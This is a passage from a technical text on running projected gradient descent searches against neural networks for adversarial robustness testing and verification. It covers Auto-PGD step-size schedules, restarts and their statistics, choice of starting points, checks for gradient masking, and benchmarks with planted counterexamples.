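The schedules above all fix the step sizes, or their distribution, before the search begins, except for AdaGrad, which also uses past gradients. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD shortens the step only when the search stops making good progress. The user chooses the number of iterations N, and the algorithm sets everything else.

The first step has length 2ε, the full width of the ball. After that, each update has two parts:

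z = P(xₜ + η · d)

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)).

Here P is the projection onto the allowed set and d is the usual PGD direction for the ball, so z is the point ordinary PGD would move to. The second line moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of the previous move, a form of momentum. Croce and Hein included it to keep some influence from previous steps, because the early steps are so long.

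The algorithm reviews the step size at a series of checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. The gap to the next is 19%, and each later gap is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With N = 100, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the objective.
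2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best value has not improved since then.

The first condition detects a search that alternates between two points, as in the example above, because only half of its steps go up. The second detects longer cycles. A search that repeats three small rises and one large fall goes up on exactly 75% of its steps, so the first condition doesn't apply, but its best value never improves.

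Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step, it also returns to the best point found so far, because shorter steps search a smaller neighbourhood, which should be the most promising one. If it halves the step at all eight checkpoints, the step falls from 2ε to ε/128.

The checkpoints scale with the iteration budget N, so a run with a larger budget spends more iterations exploring with long steps. At iteration 50, a run with a budget of 1,000 iterations has not reached its first checkpoint, and may well have a lower loss than a run with a budget of 100. In Croce and Hein's experiments, larger budgets made the loss rise more slowly but finish higher.

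### Tuning experiments

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tuned PGD against their own classifier of colour photographs. They used ε = 8/255 and five restarts, and tried three step sizes and three iteration counts. The entries are accuracy in per cent.

| Steps | η = 0.005 (0.16ε) | η = 0.01 (0.32ε) | η = 0.02 (0.64ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
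| 20 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| 40 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| 60 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 62.8 |

Extra iterations helped most with the shortest step and almost not at all with the longest. Repeated runs varied by about 0.05 points, so the differences of 0.1 points mean little. The final setting was 40 steps of 0.01, since 60 steps did no better. The step size was tuned again when the radius ε changed, using values between about ε/8 and 5ε/6.

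Accuracy varies by less than one percentage point across the table. Croce and Hein later lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 59.54% by changing the objective and targeting each wrong class in turn, which exposed errors that the attack missed at every step size in the table.

In the first of two experiments comparing Auto-PGD with fixed step sizes, Croce and Hein attacked four robust classifiers, two of digits and two of colour photographs, using 1,000 test images for each. The fixed-step searches used momentum and ran for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. Auto-PGD ran with limits from 25 to 1,000 iterations and reached a higher average loss at every limit. The fixed-step searches levelled off early at lower values, except those with extremely small steps, which took longer to level off but did no better in the end.

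The second experiment used the 43 classifiers already mentioned, with 100 iterations and five restarts for every search. The fixed-step searches used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Auto-PGD beat the best of these six on 32 classifiers when maximising cross-entropy, on 37 with the logit margin and on 35 with the difference-of-logits ratio. The comparison is demanding because a tester who runs only one fixed step size doesn't know in advance which will work best. Of the fixed-step searches, ε/4 with momentum was most often the strongest. Auto-PGD lowered the average accuracy by a further 0.84 points with cross-entropy, 0.96 with the margin and 1.94 with the ratio.

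The averages hide large differences between networks. The next table shows some of the cross-entropy results, where the fixed-step searches used no momentum. "Free" adversarial training is a version of training on PGD examples that needs less computation, and feature scattering is a defence that looked very strong when first published.

| Classifier | η = ε/10 | η = ε/4 | η = 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
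| Mądry and colleagues, photographs | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Mądry and colleagues, digits | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% | 89.40% |
| "Free" adversarial training | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |

For the first network, any reasonable step size works. For the third, ε/4 is more than a point worse than ε/10. On the feature-scattering network, the longest step does almost ten points better than ε/4 and also outperforms Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein attribute such cases to misleading gradients, which make a search with very long steps nearly random. All four figures greatly overestimate this network's robustness, since their full set of attacks lowered its accuracy to 36.64%. If 2ε turns out to be the best step size, the tester has reason to suspect that the gradients are misleading.

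### Repeated points and early stopping

A fixed-step search without momentum or randomness chooses its next point from the current one alone. If it returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same sequence from then on, and its best value can't change. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a stopping rule. The method stores a hash of each point and ends the run when a hash recurs.

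The tests covered twelve robust classifiers, with a step size of η = ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 iterations. Stopping a run when it repeated a point did not change the measured accuracies. This rule saved between 42% and 92% of the iterations on five ImageNet classifiers, and over 95% on some smaller networks. On two other classifiers it saved less than 2%, because most runs reached the limit without repeating a point.

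The observed cycles were all on the boundary of the ball, where clipping holds some pixels at their limits while others jump back and forth. Many had length two, but some were longer. On four of the five ImageNet classifiers, the median unsuccessful run repeated a point after 72 to 88 iterations. The remaining 900 or so iterations of an ordinary run would have added nothing, so a tester can use them to continue from the best point with a shorter step or to restart from a new point.

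Successful runs were much shorter, with a median of two or three steps on every network, although a few images needed far more. Doldo and colleagues note that three popular software libraries continue to the iteration limit even after finding a misclassification. Stopping at the first misclassification is correct when the tester only wants to know whether one exists, but not when the tester wants the maximum of f, for example to choose a verification threshold, because the objective may still be rising.

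Doldo and colleagues also conclude that fixed-step PGD often beats Auto-PGD. On three of the seven networks they compared, the two attacks were within about 1.3 percentage points. On the other four, Auto-PGD was weaker by 7 to 11 points. One of those four is Carmon and colleagues' network, for which Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein had obtained 61.47% under Auto-PGD on the same network, with the same radius and loss. The eight-point gap suggests that the later experiment set up Auto-PGD incorrectly, so its comparison is weak evidence against Auto-PGD. The results on repeated points don't depend on this comparison.

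### Reading a curve of best value against iterations

Plotting the current value of f and the best value so far helps the tester diagnose each run. If the best value is still rising at the last iteration, the run was too short. If the best value is flat while the current value moves up and down, the step is too long, and the tester should return to the best point and halve the step. If both are flat, the search has stopped moving, either because clipping cancels every step or because the gradient is zero. The tester can tell which by checking the gradient.

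A flat curve is harder to interpret when the step shrinks during the run, because very short steps flatten the curve even if the search is still far from a maximum. The tester can check for this by rerunning the search with twice as many iterations and the step-size schedule stretched to match. Suppose the first run gives a PGD estimate of 4.10 and the tester plans to set the threshold 0.2 above it, at 4.30. If the longer run raises the estimate to 4.11, more iterations are probably not worthwhile. If it raises the estimate to 4.40, above the planned threshold, the first run was far too short.

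The tester should look at individual inputs as well as the average. An average over a thousand images can look flat while a few are still improving, and a threshold that must hold for all of them depends on the highest value.

Even a convincing plateau can be far below the maximum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ME-Net*, proposed a defence that randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. They measured its accuracy, in combination with adversarial training, under searches of increasing length:

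| Steps | 7 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.2% | 57.5% | 55.4% | 53.5% | 52.8% |

The last tenfold increase in steps changed the accuracy by only 0.7 points, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the search had converged. Changing the step size also made little difference. With 100 steps and ten restarts, accuracy was 48.7% at η = 2/255 and 50.8% at η = 8/255. However, the accuracy had levelled off at the limit of what that particular search could find. Croce and Hein later lowered it to 30.1% with Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, and to 26.3% with several attacks combined. Because the defence is random, the gradient changes between evaluations, so they averaged 20 gradients at every step.

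The shape of the loss curve is also a poor indicator of how robust a network is. Durgule recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images for each of several clothing classifiers. The average loss levelled off before the 20th and last step, but the curves looked alike for adversarially trained networks with very different accuracies under attack. The number of steps before the first misclassification separated those networks more clearly.

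### Usual settings

For plain PGD, the most common starting point is η = ε/4. Durgule described it in 2026 as consistent with common practice, and Doldo and colleagues used it with up to 1,000 iterations. Some recent work uses more, shorter steps. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about images, uses 100 steps of 0.2/255 at a radius of 1/255, and 500 steps of 1.2/255 at a radius of 8/255, where 14 steps are enough to cross the ball.

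Published comparisons of image classifiers usually use AutoAttack, the set of attacks that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD, with 100 iterations per run. RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, evaluates its entries with AutoAttack.

A tester estimating a maximum for a verifier can first run PGD for 100 steps of size ε/4, recording the best value at every step, and then run Auto-PGD for the same number of iterations on the same objective. The higher result is the estimate. If the two results differ by more than the planned margin between estimate and threshold, at least one search stopped well short of the maximum, and the tester should increase the number of iterations before using either result.

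## Choosing the starting points and the number of restarts

A single PGD run can reach only the local maximum that its starting point leads to. In the one-dimensional example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(−x − 0.5), only runs that start below −0.5 reach the true maximum of 1.5. These starting points make up a quarter of the interval from −1 to 1, so a uniformly random start succeeds with probability 1/4.

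### The chance that every restart misses

Let p be the probability that one run from a random start reaches a given region. The run misses with probability 1 − p, and if the starts are independent, all n runs miss with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1/4, 10 restarts miss the true maximum about 5.6% of the time and 20 restarts about 0.3%. It takes 17 restarts to get below 1%. For rarer regions, getting below 1% takes many more restarts, 459 if p is 0.01 and about 4,600 if p is 0.001.

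Here p is the share of starts from which the search reaches the region. It can be far larger than the share of starts that already lie in the region. In the example, the peak is a single point, but p is still 1/4. p also depends on the objective, the step size and the number of steps, because these affect where the search ends up.

A number of restarts that is enough for one input may be too small for a whole test set. If each restart succeeds with probability p = 1/4 on each of 1,000 inputs, and every input gets 20 restarts, the search should still miss about three of them.

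### What n failures support

The tester normally doesn't know p. Suppose n independent runs have all ended below some value. If p, the chance of exceeding that value in one run, were large, n failures in a row would be unlikely. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which they would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The approximation is slightly conservative, since the exact limit is 0.26 rather than 0.3 for n = 10, and 0.0295 rather than 0.03 for n = 100. The rule also gives the number of restarts to plan for. Someone who wants a 95% chance of catching an adversarial input that one start in 1,000 would find needs about 3,000 restarts.

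The rule also applies when the value is the PGD estimate m. After n runs, we can be 95% confident that another run of the same kind has less than about a 3/n chance of exceeding m. Before any runs, the chance that run n + 1 will exceed all the earlier ones is at most 1/(n + 1), because each run is equally likely to be the highest.

A bound on p does not limit how high the missed maximum is. If the second term of the example is changed to k · ReLU(−x − 0.999), only starts below −0.999 reach the left-hand peak, so p is 0.0005 and 1,000 restarts miss the peak 61% of the time. The peak's height is 0.001k, which is 1.5 for k = 1,500 and 100 for k = 100,000. In both cases the failed runs return m = 1 and support the same bound, p < 0.003. That bound does not imply that f exceeds 1 by at most 0.3%, or anything else about f*.

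The limit applies only to a search with the same objective and step size. Starts the tester picked by hand don't count towards n, although their results are still valid lower bounds. If misleading gradients make the search fail from nearly every start, p may be so close to zero that no practical number of restarts helps.

### Two experimental histories

The results of experiments on restarts seem to conflict. In the experiment by Mądry and colleagues described earlier, 100,000 runs per image ended at similar losses. By the 3/n rule, if a much higher maximum existed for one of those images, fewer than about 3 starts in 100,000 would lead to it. The runs found a great many separate maxima. Their end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the loss dipped on the straight line between them. Because the maxima were nearly equal in height, it hardly mattered which one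 a run found.

A year later, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, reported networks on which restarts made a very large difference. They tested training methods that need little compute and add a penalty on the logits. Networks trained this way had looked robust under PGD's default settings. They tuned the step size and the number of steps, then added restarts. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3. The default search takes 40 steps of 0.01, and the tuned search takes 200 steps of about 0.2.

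| Training method | Default, one start | Tuned, one start | Tuned, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For one of the logit-pairing networks, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of all 10,000 runs on individual images and marked a loss of −log 0.1, or 2.30. Above this loss, the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability and the image is misclassified. For some images, only runs from a good starting point reached a loss that high. Plots of the loss around the images showed many local maxima, and p can be tiny on such a surface.

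The third experiment used a network that was pre-trained on a larger collection of photographs and then given standard adversarial training. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, measured 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD. With 100 steps and no restarts, accuracy was 57.2%, so the attack appeared to have converged. Mosbach then attacked the same network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and its accuracy fell to 52.9%. He used only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, and accuracy on a subset of that size can differ from accuracy on the full set by up to about three points by chance. The drop is therefore probably real, but it could be anywhere from one to seven points.

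These results can all be right, partly because they concern different networks. Penalising logits made the loss surface rugged, while adversarial training seems to leave it comparatively smooth. But a single paper can contain the same tension. On the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, 20 restarts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% at 40 steps, and from 91.8% to 89.3% at 100 steps.

The main reason is that accuracy depends on whether the margin crosses zero, and a very small rise can be enough to cross it. Suppose the final margins of the runs on one image follow a normal distribution with mean −0.10 and standard deviation 0.04, which would look tightly concentrated in a histogram. One run in 160 ends above zero, so 20 restarts find an adversarial input about 12% of the time and 1,000 restarts find one 99.8% of the time. The best of 1,000 runs averages about 0.03, only 0.13 above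 the typical run. A few dozen such images among 1,000 would lower the network's accuracy by several points, although the loss values had barely moved.

Someone choosing a threshold, unlike someone measuring accuracy, needs to know whether extra restarts could raise the estimate by more than the planned slack. If the slack is 0.5, a rise of 0.13 is harmless. But if the final values form two clusters, with a few runs far above the rest, extra restarts may raise the estimate by much more than the slack. A histogram of the final values from every run is therefore worth checking, and it requires no extra runs. A narrow histogram is reassuring about the peaks that the search can find, but the 3/n rule still applies to the others.

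### Rules for choosing starting points

The simplest starting point is the original input, at the centre of the ball. A fixed-step search from there always gives the same result, so repeating it is pointless. The centre can also be a bad place to start. On one of the networks that Mosbach and colleagues plotted, the loss had a local maximum at the original image.

Most programs draw the start uniformly from the allowed set. For a box, they draw each coordinate uniformly from its permitted range. For an L2 ball of radius ε, the usual method is to draw a random direction and then a distance of ε · u^(1/d), where d is the number of coordinates and u is uniform between 0 and 1. Drawing the distance itself uniformly would put far too many starts near the centre.

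Uniform random starts spread out well in one dimension, but with thousands of pixels they give nearly the same network output, because the random changes mostly cancel. For a linear function with d equal weights, a uniform random start in the L∞ ball typically changes the output by 1/√(3d) of the largest possible change. This is about 1% for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, so a hundred searches from uniform starts begin with almost the same logits.

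Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured this on a robust CIFAR-10 classifier. The logits of two uniform starts were on average 0.38 apart. To spread them out, the method draws a random weight wᵢ between −1 and 1 for each class and takes a few steps that increase

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_C z_C,

where zᵢ is the logit of class i and C is the number of classes. It then switches to the real objective. Every restart gets new weights, so one restart may begin where the network leans towards "cat" and the next where it leans towards "truck". Two such steps raised the average distance to 6.41. Two ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43, so the random direction in the output is what spreads the starts.

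Tashiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of start using 20 restarts and the same total number of steps. Output-diversified starts lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifier from 46.06% to 44.45% and that of an ImageNet classifier from 43.5% to 42.3%. On handwritten digits, they lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that diversified starts help more when the network is more strongly nonlinear, because differences in the input then predict differences in the output less well.

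The method loses most of its value when a network has a single output, as many controllers do, because the random direction can only raise or lower that output, and PGD already raises it. When a property layer merges several outputs into one number, the tester can apply the random weights to the outputs before that layer.

The search can also start from corners of the box. If f is linear, its maximum is at a corner, and many networks are close to linear over a small box. In the running example, the corners are −1 and 1, and starting once from each always finds the true maximum, whereas two uniform starts miss it 56% of the time. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, few enough to try them all, but with 3,072 inputs one can only sample them. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), which uses verifiers to explain a network's predictions, starts from two corners, one with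 every input at its lower limit and one with every input at its upper limit, and draws the remaining starts uniformly.

When there are few inputs, dividing the box and giving each part its own starts also helps. In the running example, four uniform starts miss the true maximum 32% of the time, while one start in each quarter of the interval always finds it because one of them always falls below −0.5. Splitting every input in two produces 2ᵈ parts, so this is as infeasible for images as trying every corner.

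An attack can use its earlier successes to choose later starting points. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* describes one such attack, A³, which uses output-diversified starts but chooses the direction from perturbations that have already caused misclassifications, rather than at random.

A search for the critical radius can use each counterexample to decide where to look for a closer one. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced an attack that starts at the original image, then restarts from random points half as far away as the closest counterexample so far. Going from 10 restarts to 100 lowered average accuracy on digits and CIFAR-10 from 46.18% to 45.47% for the L∞ norm, and from 33.26% to 29.46% for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. Extra restarts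 can evidently matter much more for one shape of allowed set than for another.

When a tester examines several radii around the same centre, the best point from one radius can also be a start for the next larger one. For example, the best point from radius 0.1 can be one of the starts for radius 0.12. The larger ball contains that point, so the estimate can't fall as the radius grows.

### Keeping the worst result for each input

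With many inputs, the program should record for each input whether any restart found a counterexample. Suppose two restarts over 100 correctly classified images each break ten different images. Accuracy is 90% whether we take the worst restart or the average. But 20 images have counterexamples, so the correct figure is 80%. Carmon and colleagues count an image as broken if the model misclassifies its perturbed version at any step of any restart.

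Under this rule, measured accuracy cannot rise as restarts are added, and it often falls very slowly. For the network of Carmon and colleagues, it was 62.7% with 2 restarts, 62.4% with 10 and 62.3% with 20. They warn that many more restarts might reduce it further, citing the 1,000-restart result for the pre-trained network. Going from 10 restarts to 20 was not enough to tell. The chance that the nth restart improves on all earlier ones shrinks roughly as 1/n, so going from 10 restarts to 20 is about as informative as going from 500 to 1,000, and a plot should use a logarithmic scale for the number of restarts.

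If the tester only wants to know which inputs have counterexamples, an input can leave the test as soon as the search finds one. The amount of computation this saves depends on the network. In the experiments of Mosbach and colleagues, a single tuned run found no counterexample for about 390 of the 1,000 digits on the logit-squeezing network, but for 927 on the adversarially trained one. Each digit that stays in the test to the end requires 10,000 runs of 200 steps, or two million gradient evaluations. For 880 such digits, the total is 1.76 billion.

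A tester estimating f* to choose a threshold has to keep such inputs in the test, for the same reason that a run shouldn't stop at its first misclassification. Once the threshold τ is fixed, the tester can safely drop them, because one input with f above τ proves the property false.

### Dividing a fixed budget between steps and restarts

Suppose the tester can afford B gradient evaluations for an input. With T steps per run, this pays for B/T runs. Write p(T) for the chance that one run of T steps succeeds. All the runs miss with probability

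(1 − p(T))^(B/T).

Longer runs are worth their cost only while p(T) is still rising quickly. The running example with η = 0.25 and a budget of 100 evaluations makes the trade-off plain:

| Steps per run | Runs | Chance that one run reaches f* | Chance that all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1/4 | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 1/4 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 50 | 1/4 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 1 | 100 | 1/8 | 1 in 630,000 |

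Two steps are enough to reach the left-hand peak from anywhere below −0.5, so further steps are wasted. With one step, only starts below −0.75 reach the peak, and the extra runs this allows don't quite make up for the smaller range of successful starts.

Deep networks need more than two steps, but published results often still favor more restarts over longer runs. For the pre-trained network, taking five times as many steps lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and adding restarts lowered it by several more. On several ImageNet classifiers, Doldo and colleagues stopped runs that repeated a point and often needed only a tenth of the usual iterations, so about ten runs could fit in the iterations of one full run. But some images need thousands of steps, so using only short runs would miss a few cases.

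Better starting points can reduce the number of gradient evaluations a search needs. Tashiro and colleagues used output-diversified starts to lower the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier to 44.00% with 20 restarts of 150 steps, or 3,000 gradient evaluations per image. The search with one run per wrong class had needed 180,000 evaluations to reach about the same accuracy. Output-diversified starts gave no similar reduction on the digit classifier, where reaching the lowest accuracy, 88.13%, took 1,000 restarts of 1,000 steps.

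Restarts also matter less if the search moves around more within a run. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) combines each new gradient with the previous search direction. With this method, five restarts of 100 steps and one run of 500 steps succeeded almost equally often. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents this as saving time, since targeted runs and output-diversified starts both rely on restarts for variety. The result is specific to that update rule, and a plain PGD run that has entered a cycle gains nothing from 400 more steps.

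*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) divides the budget by layer as well as by step. Each step normally requires a full pass forwards and backwards through the network. The method skips selected layers at selected steps, so the same computation allows more steps. Stopping early is the special case in which the last steps skip every layer, so the best skipping pattern is at least as good as the best early stop. But the number of possible patterns is enormous, so finding a good one is itself a search problem. Anyone who uses such a method for a lower bound should evaluate the final point on the complete network.

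Another way to reduce computation is to begin many runs and continue only the promising ones. The initial value of f is a poor guide to which runs are promising. In the running example, a start at 0.9 has f = 0.9 and a start at −0.6 has f = 0.3, yet the second leads to the higher peak. After one step the second run is already ahead, with f = 1.05 compared with 1 for the first. It is therefore usually worth taking a few steps in every run before selecting which to continue.

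Restarts can have an even greater advantage over extra steps when the two are compared by computing time instead of by gradient evaluations. A graphics processor can run many restarts at once, but steps must run one after another. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* first tries an ordinary ten-step PGD search and, only if that fails, runs 128 ten-step searches in parallel.

### Settings in current use

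The largest numbers of restarts are used on small networks. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, an example for the 2026 release of MATLAB, uses 10,000. ACAS Xu is a family of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, and α,β-CROWN is a verifier with a built-in PGD search. The setting comes from the verifier's developers. The networks have only five inputs, and a grid with six points along each input has 7,776 points, so 10,000 starts cover the box fairly densely. If all of them fail and the starts are independent, p is below 0.0003. The same number of failed starts around a photograph would support the same limit on p but cover almost none of the ball.

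Other verification problems use fewer restarts. zhouxingshi's *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, a settings file for a benchmark on power-grid optimisation, specifies 100. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a search from a large batch of starting points that ends as soon as one violates the property. If the verifier later has to split the allowed set into parts, it searches each part again. As with the divided interval above, each part then gets its own starting points, even if few of the original ones would have reached it.

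There is no standard number of restarts for estimating a maximum. A tester can begin with 100, double the number, and compare the rise in m with the planned slack. The size of the rise matters more than whether m rises at all. With continuous values, the best of 200 runs falls in the second hundred half the time, so even a search that is working well will often improve a little.

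## Recognising a search that has failed

More restarts eventually help if PGD failed only because its starting points happened to be bad. But some causes of failure affect nearly every start in the same way, so ten thousand runs can produce similar estimates that are all far too low. Researchers call this gradient masking when counterexamples exist but the network's gradients don't lead the search to them.

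### Causes that restarts do not cure

A flat region can cover almost the whole allowed set. Suppose an input has 3,072 values between −1 and 1, and f = ReLU(a − 0.5), where a is the average of the values. The maximum of f is 0.5, reached when every value is 1. At a uniform random start, a has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/96, so the ReLU outputs zero unless a is more than 48 standard deviations above its mean. In practice, every run starts where f and its gradient are zero, and stays there. Maximising a instead leads directly to the maximum of f, so a tester can use the value that enters a flat unit as a substitute objective while still recording f. A saturated loss also produces zero gradients, but changing the loss fixes that problem.

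Some layers have no useful derivative anywhere. For example, a layer that rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth has zero derivative except at the jumps, so backpropagation returns zero for every input. The usual fix is to keep the rounding when evaluating f but treat the layer as the identity when computing the gradient. The search direction is then approximate, but m is still a valid lower bound because every evaluation uses the real network.

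*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on traffic-sign classifiers with layers that reduce values to +1 or −1, which removes the gradients that the search follows. The verifier α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, Vibecheck to 22 and PyRAT to one. The totals don't show how much of this difference comes from the missing gradients.

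If a layer adds noise or deletes random pixels, the search can average several gradients per step, as Croce and Hein did against ME-Net. Noise also means that m can be too high. Suppose the margin at a given input averages −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of 100 evaluations there will be about 0.25, which is a false alarm. The program should re-evaluate its best point several times with fresh noise and report the average.

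Averaging can also make a search fail, as with the randomised ensembles described earlier. Suppose an ensemble picks one of two classifiers with equal probability, and their logit margins for an input x between −1 and 1 are 2x − 1 and −2x − 1. The average margin is −1 everywhere, so PGD on the average never moves. Yet at x = 1 the first classifier has a margin of 1 and is wrong, so the ensemble is wrong half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag built an attack that works through the classifiers one at a time. Under this attack, ensembles that had looked more robust than a single adversarially trained network were less robust.

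The region of counterexamples may be too small to hit by chance. If it spans 1% of the range of each of ten inputs, it fills 10⁻²⁰ of the input box. Gradients can still lead a search there if the objective rises towards the region from far away. If the objective rises only very close to the region, neither restarts nor a different loss will help much.

### Defences that masked their gradients

Several published defences against adversarial examples owed their high measured accuracy to gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially. The two remaining defences used forms of adversarial training.

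The attacks left the defences in place but found a way to compute useful gradients. One defence encoded each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones showing which of a series of levels the value exceeded. The attack replaced this encoding with a smooth function when computing gradients. For defences that transformed the image at random, the attack averaged gradients over many random transformations.

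Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Most of the original evaluations had included attacks designed for the specific defence, but all thirteen defences proved much weaker than reported. Not all of these failures were cases of gradient masking. Some evaluations had used an objective that didn't match how the defence made its decision, or had attacked only part of the system. Another error was the missing sign function described earlier.

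### Five checks

Athalye and colleagues listed symptoms of masked gradients, and the first four checks below resemble items on that list. A tester should run the checks in this order, because the early ones take little compute and expose programming errors that would make the later results hard to interpret.

1. **More steps never lower the best value.** Run the search for 100 steps and then for 1,000 from the same starts, with the same step size. The longer run repeats the first 100 steps, so its best value can't be lower. If it is, the program is probably returning the last point instead of the best one, or the network is random. A single full step that beats the iterative search is a related warning. (If the step-size schedule stretches with the budget, the two runs take different paths and a small drop means little.)

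2. **A very large radius breaks every input.** With pixels between 0 and 1, a radius of 1 lets the search reach every possible image, including images that the classifier assigns to other classes. A counterexample therefore certainly exists, and any input that survives proves that the search failed. For a network with a numerical output, the tester can take a known input with a high output and enlarge the allowed set until it contains that input. The PGD estimate should then be at least as high as the known output.

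3. **Gradient search beats random sampling.** Give both the same number of network evaluations and compare the values of f they reach, since comparing only the number of broken inputs hides most of the difference. With thousands of inputs even a tie is a bad result, because a working gradient search should be far ahead. With two or three inputs, a tie may just mean that both methods have found the maximum.

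4. **A gradient-free attack does not beat PGD.** Such an attack makes changes and keeps those that raise f, so it can cross a rounding layer. If it finds a higher value than PGD, the gradients are misleading or PGD is badly set up.

5. **Results agree across losses.** Run the search with cross-entropy, the margin and the difference-of-logits ratio, and score every point with the same objective. A gap like the 35 points on the overconfident classifier described earlier points to a saturated loss.

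In the 2026 competition, a gradient-free verifier found fewer counterexamples than a verifier that starts with PGD on one benchmark, and more on another. The gradient-free verifier, SobolBox, uses evenly spread samples and black-box optimisation. The other, SuperSimple, is deliberately minimal. On a set of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples that exist and SobolBox found 203. On networks that encode logic puzzles, where 50 properties are false by construction, SobolBox found 49 counterexamples and SuperSimple found 34. A valid counterexample on these networks must have every input equal to 0 or 1, and SobolBox has a mode for such problems that rounds its samples.

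The next table shows whether each check would normally reveal each cause of failure.

| Cause | More steps | Very large radius | Random sampling | Gradient-free attack | Other losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat region | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Saturated loss | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rounding layer | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Noise in the network | yes | no | no | no | no |
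| Averaged ensemble | no | yes | if scored by error rate | if scored by error rate | sometimes |
| Narrow region | no | no | no | no | no |

Like PGD, a gradient-free attack gets stuck on a large flat region because no small change raises f. Changing the loss doesn't help with a rounding layer because every loss gets its gradient through that layer. The large-radius check can also pass when the search fails only at the small radius, since a large ball contains many counterexamples that are easy to find.

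None of the five checks detects counterexamples confined to a narrow region of the allowed set. PGD can therefore pass all five and outperform every other search while still missing a counterexample.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

Showing that a search has missed a narrow region requires knowing where the region is. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain counterexamples at known places, to test whether verifiers are sound, meaning that they never report a false property as proved. Many verifiers run an attack first and begin the proof only if the attack fails, so the counterexamples had to be hard for attacks to find. This also makes the benchmark a test of PGD.

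The 26 networks are small, with 10, 25 or 75 input dimensions and two classes, and were trained on random inputs with random labels. For each network, Zhou and colleagues chose ten inputs to receive a planted counterexample and ten regular inputs without one. They placed each counterexample at random near a corner of a box of radius 0.2 or 0.5 around the input, moving every coordinate by between 98% and 100% of the radius.

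The training loss had two parts. One was ordinary adversarial training on the inputs that PGD finds. The other pushed the network towards the wrong label at each planted point:

max(0, z_right − z_wrong + 0.01).

This part becomes zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so nothing pushes the lead any higher. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead made the counterexample easier for attacks to find.

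The two parts conflict because correcting one point near the planted counterexample tends to spoil others. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the PGD results from the last 300 passes through the data as well as the newest ones. With both techniques, four test configurations produced an average of 5.8 to 10 hidden counterexamples out of ten. The average fell to between 0 and 1.2 without the cap on the lead, and to zero when training used only the newest PGD results, as in ordinary adversarial training.

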